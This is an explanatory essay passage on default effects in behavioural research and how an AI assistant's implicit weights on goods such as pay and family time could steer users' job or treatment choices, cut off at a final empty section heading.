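# What default effects predict about the influence of an AI assistant's built-in value weights

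## Defaults and the weights an assistant gives to different goods

A default is the option that applies to a person who does nothing. For example, a printer uses one side of the paper or both until somebody changes the setting, and a new employee is in or out of the company pension until they choose otherwise. The default effect is the change in what people end up with when the default changes and the options stay the same. Researchers have studied it mainly in retirement saving, organ donation and consumer purchases, where an organisation can change the default without removing any options.

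An AI assistant's value weights act as a less familiar kind of default when people ask it to help them choose a job, a home or a medical treatment. These choices involve tradeoffs, such as pay against free time, or a longer life against fewer side effects. The assistant cannot recommend anything without giving some of these goods more weight than others, and when the user has not stated any priorities, it uses its own.

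Most research on defaults compares an opt-in design, in which a person must act to join, with an opt-out design, in which a person must act to stay out. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with an organ donation form. The opt-in version reads "If you want to be an organ donor, please check here", and the opt-out version replaces "want" with "don't want". They define the default effect as the difference in choice between the opt-out and opt-in conditions.

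Active choice is a design with no default, in which the person must state a choice to continue. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, describe an American company that required new employees to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. But the company treated a missing form as a refusal to join, although it did not publicise this rule. Someone always has to decide what happens to people who never answer, so in practice active choice often still includes a default, though it applies to few people.

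### Two jobs and one weight

A value weight is a number for how much one good, such as pay, counts relative to the others in a decision. Such weights are usually applied in a weighted sum. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes this method for civil servants choosing between options when their objectives conflict. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by its criterion's weight, and adds up the products. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

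Take a person with two job offers and two concerns. Job A scores 9 out of 10 on pay and 5 on family time. Job B scores 5 on pay and 8 on family time. Write w for the weight on pay, which leaves 1 − w for family time. The totals are then:

- Job A: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w
- Job B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

Job A wins when 5 + 4w is greater than 8 − 3w, which happens when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A leads by 4 points on pay and B leads by 3 points on family time, so the threshold is B's lead divided by the sum of the two leads.

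| Weight on pay (w) | Job A | Job B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.80 | 7.40 | B |
| 0.35 | 6.40 | 6.95 | B |
| 3/7 | 6.71 | 6.71 | tie |
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 6.50 | A |
| 0.80 | 8.20 | 5.60 | A |

An assistant that gives the two goods equal weight recommends A, by 7 to 6.5. A user who gives pay a weight of 0.35 should pick B, by 6.95 to 6.4. If she follows the assistant, she loses 0.55 points by her own weights, and she may see nothing wrong with the advice, since A is the better job for someone who cares equally about both goods.

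For this pair of jobs, default weights mislead only people whose own weight lies on the other side of 3/7 from the default, however large or small the difference. A user with a weight of 0.45 also differs from the assistant, but A is still the right job for him, by 6.8 to 6.65. An assistant that used 0.9 instead of 0.5 would give both users the same advice, but moving the default from 0.45 to 0.40 would reverse it. Checking where the preferred option changes as the weights change is a form of sensitivity analysis. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, another British government guide, treats the opportunity to do this as the chief merit of multi-criteria decision analysis.

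These numbers also depend on how each good is scaled. Suppose the assistant scored each good only from the worse of the two offers to the better one. Job A would then get 10 on pay and 0 on family time, and job B the reverse. Equal weights would give both jobs a score of 5, although neither job has changed. The user who held a weight of 0.35 on the old scales would need a weight of about 0.42 on the new ones to express the same preference, and she would still choose B, because the threshold has moved to 0.5. For this reason the Government Analysis Function rejects weights that people assign by looking at the names of the criteria. People tend to give safety a high weight, for instance, because it sounds important, even when the options hardly differ on it. In the recommended method, swing weighting, people compare the gain from worst to best on one scale with the gain from worst to best on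 another.

A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two goods does not depend on the level of a third. A parent who would give up pay for family time only if the office were close to the school breaks this assumption. According to the guide, analysts should treat the answer "it depends" as a warning sign. The two-job example leaves out such complications, but they are common in real decisions about work or treatment.

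### Preselecting an option and preselecting a weight

An option default preselects one of the options, as when a careers website shows both job offers with job A already ticked. Default weights are the value weights an assistant or tool applies when the user has stated none. They don't preselect a job, but in the example a default weight of 0.5 on pay still leads to a recommendation of job A.

The distinction between option defaults and default weights matters because nearly all the classic research concerns option defaults. A pre-ticked box beside job A affects one decision, and the person can see it. A default weight on pay affects every comparison of jobs that the assistant makes for users who have not stated their priorities. It favours the better-paid job in some comparisons and not in others, so a single user has little chance of spotting a pattern. It is also harder to correct than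 a tick, which a person can simply move. She has to notice the weight, know her own priorities and put them into words, or else reject the advice outright.

On the other hand, default weights can fail to affect the user's choice in more ways. They may produce the same recommendation as the user's own weights would, or the user may reject the recommendation and choose the other job. Any estimate of their influence has to allow for both possibilities.

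### Where an assistant's weights sit

Sometimes the weights are settings that the user can see and change. A job-search tool might show a slider between pay and family time, with the marker in the middle until the user moves it. The starting settings can also differ between users. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for preference models, which predict what a person will choose. The method finds the considerations that matter in a set of choice problems, describes each in ordinary language, and lets users inspect and edit what the model has inferred about them. Inferred weights are still defaults until the user confirms or changes them, because the user has not stated them.

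More often a person types a question about two job offers and receives a few paragraphs of advice. The language model that produces the advice need not store a number for pay or for family time, so "weights" here describes the tradeoffs that the advice implies. If an assistant recommends A over B, and only pay and family time matter, its advice implies a weight on pay above 3/7, or about 0.43. A third job that scores 6 on pay and 8 on family time loses to A only if the weight on pay is above 0.5. An assistant that prefers A to B but prefers the third job to A therefore behaves as though its weight on pay were between 0.43 and 0.5.

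Researchers use larger versions of the same procedure. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) varied the attributes of invented freelancers independently, had a language model score each freelancer against a project, and fitted a weighted sum to the scores. They call the results "implicit weights" and note that the procedure does not assume the model itself computes a sum. They also warn that a different wording of the request might have drawn out different criteria. An implied weight therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and it may change when the question does.

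Relative weights can also be expressed in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a model's choices between hotel rooms to estimate how many more Hong Kong dollars the model would pay for a harbour view than for a city view. In the two-job example, the exchange rate between pay and family time is w/(1 − w), where w is the weight on pay. At equal weights, one point of pay is worth one point of family time, but at a weight of 0.35 it is worth only about 0.54 of a point.

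Asking the model for its reasons can't replace this kind of measurement. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, separates the attributes that models mention in their explanations from those that affect their choices, since the two can differ. For example, an assistant giving career advice may discuss work-life balance while its recommendations tend to favor higher-paying jobs.

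OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out some of its intended defaults in the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults "overridable starting points", meaning the assistant's best guess at what to do when the user or developer has not specified a preference. Its examples include tone, depth and format, but value weights fit the description equally well. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, distinguishes defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from defaults that context, background knowledge or the user's history can also override. If value weights belong to the more flexible kind, a user who mentions a newborn child may shift the assistant's weighting towards family time without stating any priority. Whether a user has expressed a weight is less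 clear in conversation than on an enrolment form.

The weights can also take effect without a recommendation, when the assistant is an agent that acts for the user. Suppose a user tells an agent to search for openings and send out applications. With a weight of 0.5 on pay, it might apply for jobs like A and pass over jobs like B, and the user might never learn that B existed. According to OpenAI's account of its Model Spec, agents should fill in details the user left out, while limiting side effects and preferring reversible steps. Reversibility protects the user only if she finds out what the agent did. This case most closely resembles automatic enrolment in a pension. The agent turns its default weights into an option default, because the user gets job A unless she steps in.

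### How to express the size of a default effect

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, which is the share of people who choose an option when it is the default minus the share who choose it when it is not. If 60 people in 100 take job A when it is the default and 40 in 100 take it when it is not, the gap is 20 percentage points. This is also a 50 percent increase, and reports that mix the two expressions can make the same result look very different. If nobody reacts against the default, 40 of the 100 people take A in either case, 40 turn it down in either case, and 20 take A only when it is the default.

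For default weights, the same measure would compare the share of people who take job A when the assistant's weight on pay is 0.5 with the share who take it when the weight is 0.35 and the assistant recommends B.

Some studies record whether people enrol in a plan and others record how much money they give or save, so percentage points do not suit every study. To pool the results, researchers convert each one to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If one group saves an average of 6 percent of its pay, another saves 4 percent, and the standard deviation within the groups is 4 percentage points, then d is (6 − 4)/4, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

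For yes-or-no outcomes, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculate d with an arcsine transformation. In its standard form, it takes twice the arcsine of the square root of each share, in radians, and subtracts one result from the other. For shares of 60 and 40 percent, d is 1.77 − 1.37, or about 0.40. The transformation is necessary because yes-or-no answers vary less when nearly everyone gives the same one. The same 20-point gap between 10 and 30 percent therefore counts as a larger effect, with d at about 0.52. Converting d back into a number of people requires knowing how many would have chosen the option anyway.

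It remains open how much an assistant's default weights would change what people end up with when they have not stated their own, and whether any default can be neutral when even equal weights recommend one of the two jobs. The evidence on influence starts with why people keep defaults, which may be that a default reads as advice, saves effort or feels like something they already have. Next come experiments in consumer settings, company records on retirement saving, organ donation laws, and meta-analyses. Experiments with AI systems that leaned one way, and data on how deployed assistants lean and how often their users change the settings, then test influence more directly. Together, this evidence allows a rough prediction for cases like the two jobs, and the question of neutrality comes after that.

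## Why people keep a default, and whether telling them changes it

Researchers explain default effects mainly by endorsement, ease and endowment. Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Ease means that keeping the default saves people the effort of changing it and of working out what they want instead. Endowment means that people feel they already have the default, so any other option looks partly like a loss.

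These explanations are hard to separate in practice. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, tried to sort 61 studies by explanation but could not do so with confidence because several explanations usually apply at once. An employee who stays in a pension plan may trust the employer, dislike forms and think of membership as something she already has, and her enrolment record would not show which of these kept her in the plan. Jachimowicz and colleagues coded the three explanations across 58 datasets but advise caution in interpreting the result. Experiments that vary or measure one explanation at a time are more informative.

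The best default also depends on why people keep it. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, model a planner who does not know whether people keep a default because it suits them or by mistake. Depending on which is true, the best policy is either to minimize the number of people who opt out or to push people into an active choice.

### What each explanation predicts for default weights

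In the two-job example, the user would give pay a weight of 0.35, but the assistant uses 0.5 and recommends job A. If the assistant influences her through endorsement, her trust in it should matter most. She should follow the advice more readily if she thinks the assistant knows the job market and gains nothing from her decision, and less readily if she knows the field well herself. An assistant gives advice openly, while a pre-ticked box only hints at it, so endorsement could be at least as strong here as on a form. But she would be trusting the recommendation, and she may never learn that a pay weight of 0.5 produced it.

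If people keep defaults because it is easy, default weights should have the largest effects where they are hard to find or express, so a weight in a conversation should be stickier than one on a slider. Someone with both job offers in front of her can turn down the recommended job A with little effort, so ease does more to keep her from changing the weight than from rejecting the recommendation. Rejecting it takes the most effort when an agent sends out the applications without showing her job B.

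The endowment effect should matter little for weights the user never saw, because people can hardly feel the loss of something they did not know they had. It may matter somewhat for a slider that has been set to the middle for months, and more for things an agent has already obtained for the user, such as an interview for job A.

### Defaults that people read as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects occur partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitudes. An employer who enrols everyone in a pension plan presumably thinks saving is wise. An employee who infers this has learned something, so keeping the default need not be lazy or irrational.

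*The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also finds evidence in pension data that workers take their employer's choice as an endorsement. It reports that workers are more likely to put their own contributions into company stock when the employer's matching contribution is in company stock. The match does not require this, and if anything, workers who already receive company stock have less reason to buy more.

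*A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, by Tannenbaum, distinguishes passive defaults, under which nothing happens unless people act, from active ones such as automatic enrolment. Both affect choices, but the existing evidence suggests that people keep the default especially often under automatic enrolment. Tannenbaum's explanation is that active defaults give people more information, because an employer who enrols everybody has made a decision, while one who enrols nobody may not have thought about the matter. An AI assistant's equal weights on pay and family time could resemble the passive case. A user may think the weights reflect no opinion, which would make her less likely to treat them as advice but would also give her less reason to question them.

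If people treat a default as advice, they should drop it when they distrust the adviser. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) describes a 2004 study in which Brown and Krishna tested this. Participants chose features of products such as music keyboards. Some read only generic information about the seller, and others also read that the seller had financial troubles and might go out of business. The second group was more likely to switch away from the default, and the default effect disappeared. The seller's finances changed neither the options nor the effort of switching, so ease and endowment don't explain the change very well.

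Defaults can also backfire. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite a study of parents deciding whether their sons should receive the HPV vaccine. When the default was no vaccination, 75 percent agreed to vaccinate, compared with 52 percent when the default was vaccination. Distrust could explain this result, but the percentages do not show whether the parents felt pushed or reacted to something else.

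Expertise weakens the effect too. According to Lemken's review, one study found that defaults did not steer experts in the subject. Another found that changing the default settings of a hospital's mechanical ventilators did not by itself significantly alter how often physicians followed the updated recommendations. A quarterly email comparing each physician's record with the clinic's average raised compliance from 59.3 to 75.5 percent, and the two measures together raised it to 87.8 percent. Ventilator settings are closer to default weights than most of the defaults in this literature, because they are numbers inside a tool. But physicians know what the numbers mean and are responsible for them, which is rarely true of people who ask an assistant about a job.

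An experiment with a mock government website compared preselecting an option with openly endorsing it. When participants had to choose without a default, 46 percent selected an electronic identity card. Either preselecting the card or telling people that 77 percent had opted for it raised the share to about three quarters, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which could mean that preselection already works partly as advice. However, each separate gain was nearly 30 points, so adding both to the base of 46 percent would have put the share above 100 percent.

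### Effort and the time available

The cleanest test of ease keeps the default the same and changes only how hard it is to leave. Lemken found a single experiment that made this comparison directly. Participants received money and faced a preselected donation. When they could change it freely, 34 percent accepted the default and gave away the maximum. When they first had to solve small puzzles to change it, 59 percent did. The puzzles gave participants no information about whether donating was a good idea, so the 25 extra percentage points must come from effort.

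The NBER pension summary describes "quick enrollment", in which employees still have to act to join, but the employer presets the contribution rate and the investments. Participation is higher than under standard enrolment and lower than under automatic enrolment. Simplifying the decision therefore gets some people to join, but not as many as also removing the need to act.

Time is another way to vary effort. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which participants could donate 10 cents they had earned in an earlier task. For some the default was to give the money to charity, and for others it was to keep it. In the first experiment, with 122 people online, the default made no difference overall (50 percent donated under one default and 48 percent under the other). Among those who decided in less than about 1.6 seconds, more people donated when donation was the default. Among those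 who took longer than about 3.9 seconds, fewer people donated when it was the default. People chose their own pace, so quick and slow participants may have differed in other ways.

The next experiments therefore randomly gave participants either 2 seconds or as long as they liked. The table shows the share who donated. The pooled row combines data from the authors' experiments and pilots, including the two above it.

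| Experiment | Time allowed | Default: donate | Default: keep | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | 2 seconds | 73% | 31% | 42 |
| | Unlimited | 50% | 57% | −7 |
| Third (222 people) | 2 seconds | 86% | 32% | 54 |
| | Unlimited | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| Pooled (2,359 decisions) | 2 seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 |
| | Unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 |

The fourth experiment, with 637 Americans, repeated the pattern. With unlimited time, 66 percent donated under the donation default and 64 percent under the other. White and colleagues describe the effect without a time limit as trivial or nonexistent. That description fits the second and fourth experiments better than the third, where a 17-point gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pooled gap of 10 points was significant.

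The 2-second condition is harder to interpret. In the third experiment, people under the limit took 2 seconds on average with very little spread, so many may have run out of time with the default still selected. This would still be a default effect as defined here, since they got the default by doing nothing. But it would reflect how fast people can click more than how they weigh a decision.

Earlier studies had found that the time people took to decide made no difference. In one experiment with light bulbs, people who took about 23 seconds kept the default 56.9 percent of the time, and people who took about 64 seconds kept it 62.3 percent of the time, a difference that was not significant. White and colleagues reply that even the quicker group had plenty of time. Both results can hold if time matters only when people have too little of it to consider the alternative at all. Time cannot be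 the whole explanation, though, because White and colleagues' list of earlier studies includes pension enrolment, where the default effect is large even though people usually have a long time to decide.

Whether a person keeps an assistant's weights may depend on how long they think about the weights, rather than about the decision as a whole. A user can think about two job offers for two weeks without considering how the assistant balanced pay against family time. The donation experiments would then suggest that users tend to keep the weights even when they decide slowly. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include a choice with hidden weights.

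### Ownership and the order of thoughts

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) used the light bulb choice to compare all three explanations. Members of an online panel were asked to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 new bulbs. The bulbs were either incandescent, at a total cost of $9, or compact fluorescent, which use less electricity, at $54. The contractor offered to switch to the other kind without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 43.8 percent chose incandescent bulbs when these were already in place, compared with 20.2 percent when the contractor had fitted fluorescent ones.

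Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts and marked each as for or against one of the bulbs. Dinner and colleagues were testing query theory, the idea that people search their memory by asking one question at a time, and that answering early questions makes it harder to recall answers to later ones. A default would then work by changing which question comes first. Participants tended to list more merits of the bulbs already fitted, and to list them earlier. Among the half whose order of thoughts most favoured fluorescent bulbs, 9.3 percent chose incandescent ones, compared with 59.5 percent in the other half.

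The experiment gave little support to the rival explanations. Participants rated whether they had chosen as they did because "the contractor appeared to want me to select that option", and whether the option was easier to choose. Neither rating predicted who kept the default. In a second experiment the ease rating did, but not once the analysis included the participants' listed thoughts. These ratings are a weak test of endorsement, because people who take a hint from a contractor may not notice or admit it. The listed thoughts may also not have caused the choices, since someone who already leans towards the fitted bulbs will think of reasons for them first.

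In the third experiment, Dinner and colleagues therefore told 126 participants which option to think about first. The choices of the two default groups differed by 39 percentage points when the order matched the default, and by a non-significant 7 points when it ran against the default. Dinner and colleagues concluded that reversing the order eliminated the default effect. But the 39-point gap combines the effects of default and order, because one group had the fluorescent default and considered fluorescent first, while the other had the incandescent default and considered incandescent first. Averaged over the two orders, the default still shifted choices by 23 points, or by 16 if the 7-point difference ran against it. The order of thoughts can clearly offset a default, but the experiment does not establish that defaults work by changing that order.

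A user who never sees the assistant's weight on pay cannot feel that she owns it, but the weight could still affect the order in which she considers pay and family time. An assistant that weighs pay heavily may open its answer with the salary and mention family time two paragraphs later. Dinner and colleagues' participants produced their own thoughts, so the effect of reading someone else's could be weaker or stronger.

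Chandrashekar and Fillon tested endowment on almost the same tradeoff as the two-job example. They asked 1,072 Americans to compare a job paying $600 a week with 20 days of paid holiday and one paying $630 with 10 days. Some participants had no default, while others imagined that they already had one of the jobs and could switch to the other. Among those asked which job they would choose, the reported odds ratios imply that about 76 percent took the job with more holiday when there was no default, 70 percent when it was their current job and 61 percent when the better-paid job was. The gap between the two defaults is therefore about 9 points, but the job with more holiday was no more popular as the current job than with no default.

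Other features of the question mattered more. When Chandrashekar and Fillon asked which job people would reject, the share ending up with more holiday fell from 69.1 to 54.4 percent across the default conditions. A similar question about two medicines, one cheaper and the other needing fewer doses, showed no default effect. The choices were imaginary and every participant saw the jobs before the medicines, so the numbers may not carry over to real decisions. Still, if imagining that they already hold a job makes people so little more likely to keep it, a sense of owning a value weight they can't see is unlikely to add much to its influence.

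### Telling people about the default

A nudge steers behaviour by changing how options are presented, without bans or financial incentives, and defaults are the best-known kind. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that most nudges are acceptable only if people keep control of their behaviour and can see what is going on. But he also thought that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark", which would force a choice between honest defaults and effective ones.

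Disclosure could weaken or strengthen a default's influence. It may prompt people to think about a choice they would have let pass, making them less likely to keep the default just because it is easy. People who realise that someone is steering them may also resist to assert their freedom. But depending on the wording, disclosure may make the default sound more like a recommendation.

Many experiments have compared a group given a default without comment with a group given the same default and a message about it. The message might mention that the default exists, what its designer hopes to achieve, how it is supposed to work or who set it. Bruns and others (2018), for example, reported three laboratory experiments on environmental donations in Germany and the Netherlands, with 333, 210 and 212 participants. Two Dutch field experiments on food choices had 589 and 1,090 participants.

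*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Telling people about a nudge slightly increased its effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people kept a default without being told about the nudge, an increase of that size would mean about 56 percent kept it when told.

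The gain may not be real, because small studies tended to report larger gains, which is a typical sign of publication bias. Two corrections for this bias put the effect slightly below zero, at −0.09 and −0.04, with intervals that include zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Effects averaged 0.04 in preregistered studies, where the plans were published in advance, and 0.16 in the others, but that difference was not significant. Bruns and colleagues found no advantage for open nudges over hidden ones in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. They also suspect that some of the larger gains came from messages that explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which added a request to the disclosure.

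The evidence against Bovens's prediction is stronger than the evidence for a gain from disclosure. Lemken's narrative review also found open and hidden defaults about equally effective. But most of the experiments took place online with little at stake, and only the two food experiments tested disclosure in the field, where its effect was close to zero (0.02). Nearly all the experiments disclosed a default that selected an option people could see. Telling a user that the assistant weighs pay and family time equally would be more useful because she could compare that weighting with her own priorities. It might change her decision even if a general notice about defaults would not.

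The effect of a disclosure also depends on what it reveals. Telling people that a default is meant to influence them does not tell them whether its designer's interests conflict with their own. News that a keyboard seller was short of money suggested such a conflict, and people moved away from the default. Researchers have tested warnings that an AI system's suggestions are biased in separate experiments, and these warnings may be closer to the news about the keyboard seller.

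Bruns and colleagues analysed people's judgments separately from their behaviour. They found no reliable effect of disclosure on either favourable reactions, such as trust in the source, or unfavourable ones, such as a sense of threatened freedom. The estimates were 0.04 and 0.05, and both intervals included zero. The nine results on how people saw the source averaged 0.13, which may indicate a more favourable view but is also compatible with no change. However, in surveys they cite, public support is higher for open nudges than for hidden ones.

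Such judgments can depend on things unrelated to disclosure. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions*, found that people's views of behavioural policy tools followed their politics when the examples carried partisan cues, and that these partisan differences disappeared without the cues. People seemed to confuse their opinion of the method with their opinion of the policy's aim or sponsor. So someone may dislike a default because of who set it and still keep it, or approve of it and opt out. Asking users whether they mind an assistant having built-in value weights would not show how many of them follow its advice.

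## Experiments with defaults in consumer settings

In electricity, web search and online privacy, researchers have changed the default for some people, or changed how hard it was to leave, and recorded what people did. Contracts and browsing records can show how many people follow a default, whatever they think of it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger average effects in consumer domains than elsewhere, so these results may overstate how much a default would influence a choice of job or medical treatment.

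### Electricity contracts

Choosing green electricity often means weighing the environment against a slightly higher price. In *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) randomly varied the default for German households buying electricity. Nearly 42,000 households took part, and the green contract cost about $21 more a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. About 7 percent of households bought the green contract when they had to select it, while about 70 percent kept it when it was already selected and they could decline it. The researchers had expected the default to double purchases at best.

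Under opt-in, 93 percent of households acted as though green electricity were worth less than $21 a year to them, while under opt-out only 30 percent did. Because the households were assigned to a default at random, the two groups are unlikely to have held different values. For most of these households, then, the choice reflects the default they received and is weak evidence of how they weigh money against the environment.

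Support for the Green party in a household's county predicted purchases only under opt-in. Ebeling and Lotz take this as a sign that a default may override people's motives. County votes are a crude measure of a household's values, but if the pattern holds, a default can hide differences between people that an opt-in design would reveal.

Follow-up experiments suggested that the effect did not come from households failing to notice the default. Lotz's explanation is that people who think of themselves as green can easily find excuses for not selecting a green contract, but find it harder to turn one down. Moving a preset slider might feel similar, because a user who lowers the weight on family time has to state that she cares about it less than the preset implies. Lotz also warned against reading too much into the result, because green electricity was extremely cheap in the trial.

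The effect can last for years. University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* reports on two Swiss suppliers, serving about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses in total, that made a slightly more expensive renewable tariff the default. At one supplier, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97 to 15 percent, and 80 percent were still on the green tariff in year 6. The other supplier had similar results. Small and medium-sized businesses kept the green tariff somewhat less often (71 percent in year 6 at the first supplier), perhaps because they watch their costs more closely. The study compared customers before and after the change and had no randomized control group, but a gradual change in taste could hardly explain so large a fall.

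The IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes a randomised British experiment whose results challenge most of the laboratory evidence on green defaults. There were still signs that such defaults can influence consumers, but the institute warns that the outcome probably depends on the context.

*Default Effects and Follow-on Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on a default that could raise or lower a household's bill. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District in California randomly assigned customers to be offered new tariffs for the summers of 2012 and 2013. One tariff charged 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 pm on summer weekdays, when the standard tariff charged 9 to 18 cents. The other charged 75 cents in those hours, but only on 12 days each summer. Both were slightly cheaper than the standard tariff the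 rest of the time. Some households had to opt in, while others were enrolled unless they opted out.

About 20 percent of the opt-in households joined after two mailings, a notice on the door and a long telephone campaign. More than 95 percent of the opt-out households stayed, although the utility had expected only about half to do so. At the end of the second summer, 89.4 percent of the opt-out group for the 12-day tariff were still on it. Participation in the opt-in groups had fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the gap was still around 70 points. It lasted partly because nobody in the opt-in groups could join after June 2012. These figures exclude households that moved, about a quarter of the total.

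About half of the households would have paid less on the new tariffs without changing their habits, and the rest would have paid more. Yet Fowlie and colleagues found a "striking lack of correlation" between what households chose and what they stood to save, which suggests that people didn't keep the default only when it suited them. They think inattention explains this best, and that it may have been reasonable given how little most households could gain from studying the choice. This is worrying for default weights, because it suggests that when the stakes are small, the users whom an assistant's weights mislead may be no more likely than others to reject its advice. A larger decision, such as whether to accept a job offer, should get more attention.

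Passive customers, who stayed when enrolled by default but would not have joined on their own, made up more than 70 percent of the sample. They still cut their electricity use at peak times by about half as much as customers who opted in. A default can therefore change later behaviour as well as the initial choice. Someone who takes the better-paid job on an assistant's advice may likewise adapt to it, which would make the original mismatch harder to see.

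### Default search engines

People might stay with Google because they tried the alternatives and disliked them, never seriously considered them, or haven't got round to switching. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed a field experiment that could distinguish between these reasons, which a simple comparison of default and non-default users can't do. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and followed 1,461 of them for two months. About 96 percent used Google at the start.

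The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups. Some made an active choice of search engine, with step-by-step help to set the one they wanted. Others could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then received no further instructions. A larger group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then made an active choice between Google and Bing. The table shows the average share of searches that each group made on Bing.

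| Treatment of Google users | While paid to use Bing | End of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No change (control) | not paid | 1% |
| Active choice | not paid | 2.5% |
| Bing for two days, then no instructions | 73% | about 40% |
| Bing for two weeks, then active choice | 60% | 22% |

Active choice barely affected Google's share. Only 1.2 percent of these users switched, even though 56 percent of Google users had given the browser's default as a reason for using Google. But among people who had switched to Bing for two weeks, 33 percent kept it when they were free to choose. In an exit survey, 66 percent of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Most Google users had therefore rejected Bing because of their beliefs about it, with little recent experience of using it.

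The two-day group shows how much of the effect comes from inertia. Of the users who still had Bing after two months, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. The difference between 40 and 22 percent at the end gives a similar impression, but it isn't a clean measure because the groups had used Bing for different lengths of time, and 81 percent accepted the two-day offer, compared with 58 percent for the two-week offer at the same price.

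Allcott and colleagues then used a model based on these results to predict what different policies would do. A choice screen on Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but consumers would lose satisfaction worth an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before. The estimates are for desktop users, and the participants had above-average incomes and education.

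The delayed choice suggests that assistants would do better to ask users about their value weights after showing them how different weights change the recommendations. A new user who is asked how much pay should count against family time may give a number she has never tested, and she might give a different one after seeing which jobs the assistant recommends at several weights. Asking her only at the start would be like the choice screen, which let people act on untested beliefs.

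In an article for ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, Vásquez Duque describes a survey experiment that compared defaults with forced choice. Participants could win a bonus by finding the answers to trivia questions online. Half had to choose which application to use, and the researcher assigned the other half one by default. Being the default raised the chance that people used a search engine by about 50 percent for every engine except Google, and raised the chance that they used a weather application by about 30 percent. These are presumably percentage points, since he defines the effect as a difference in probability. Google gained nothing from being the default because most people who had to choose picked it anyway.

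### Cookie banners

Privacy choices are smaller than a choice of search engine, but people face them far more often. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track its visitors. They paid Americans to install a browser extension that showed one of six banner designs, chosen at random for each new website. The 563 people in the final sample visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed normally for a week.

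The plainest banner had buttons to accept all cookies, reject all but the essential ones, and open the settings. During normal browsing, people accepted all cookies 61 percent of the time, rejected the nonessential ones 14 percent of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22 percent of the time. When someone closes the banner, the website applies its own default, which in the United States is normally to accept cookies. But 52 percent of participants believed that closing it meant rejecting them.

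Farronato and colleagues randomised how hard each option on the banner was to reach. Moving "reject" into the settings menu lowered rejections by 9 percentage points during normal browsing. Moving "accept" there lowered acceptances by 43 points, and most of those people closed the banner instead of looking for the missing option. Changing the order or colour of the buttons shifted acceptances and rejections by less than 4 points. The experiment does not measure a default effect directly, because they did not randomise what happened when people closed the banner. If the same people closed it under either default, changing the default from acceptance to rejection would alter the outcome in about 22 percent of cases.

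The banner results suggest that obstacles matter more than the prominence of visible options. If so, users would be less likely to change default weights in a conversation than on a slider.

The study also compared repeated choices with a single setting for the whole browser. People spent about 7 seconds on each plain banner. In the researchers' model, a browser-wide setting was worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best site-by-site banner, mainly because it saved time. Of the participants, 62 percent said they would prefer such a tool. A weight that an assistant remembers would also save its user from repeating herself, but if she set it carelessly, the mistake would affect every later recommendation.

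### Sort orders and preset weights

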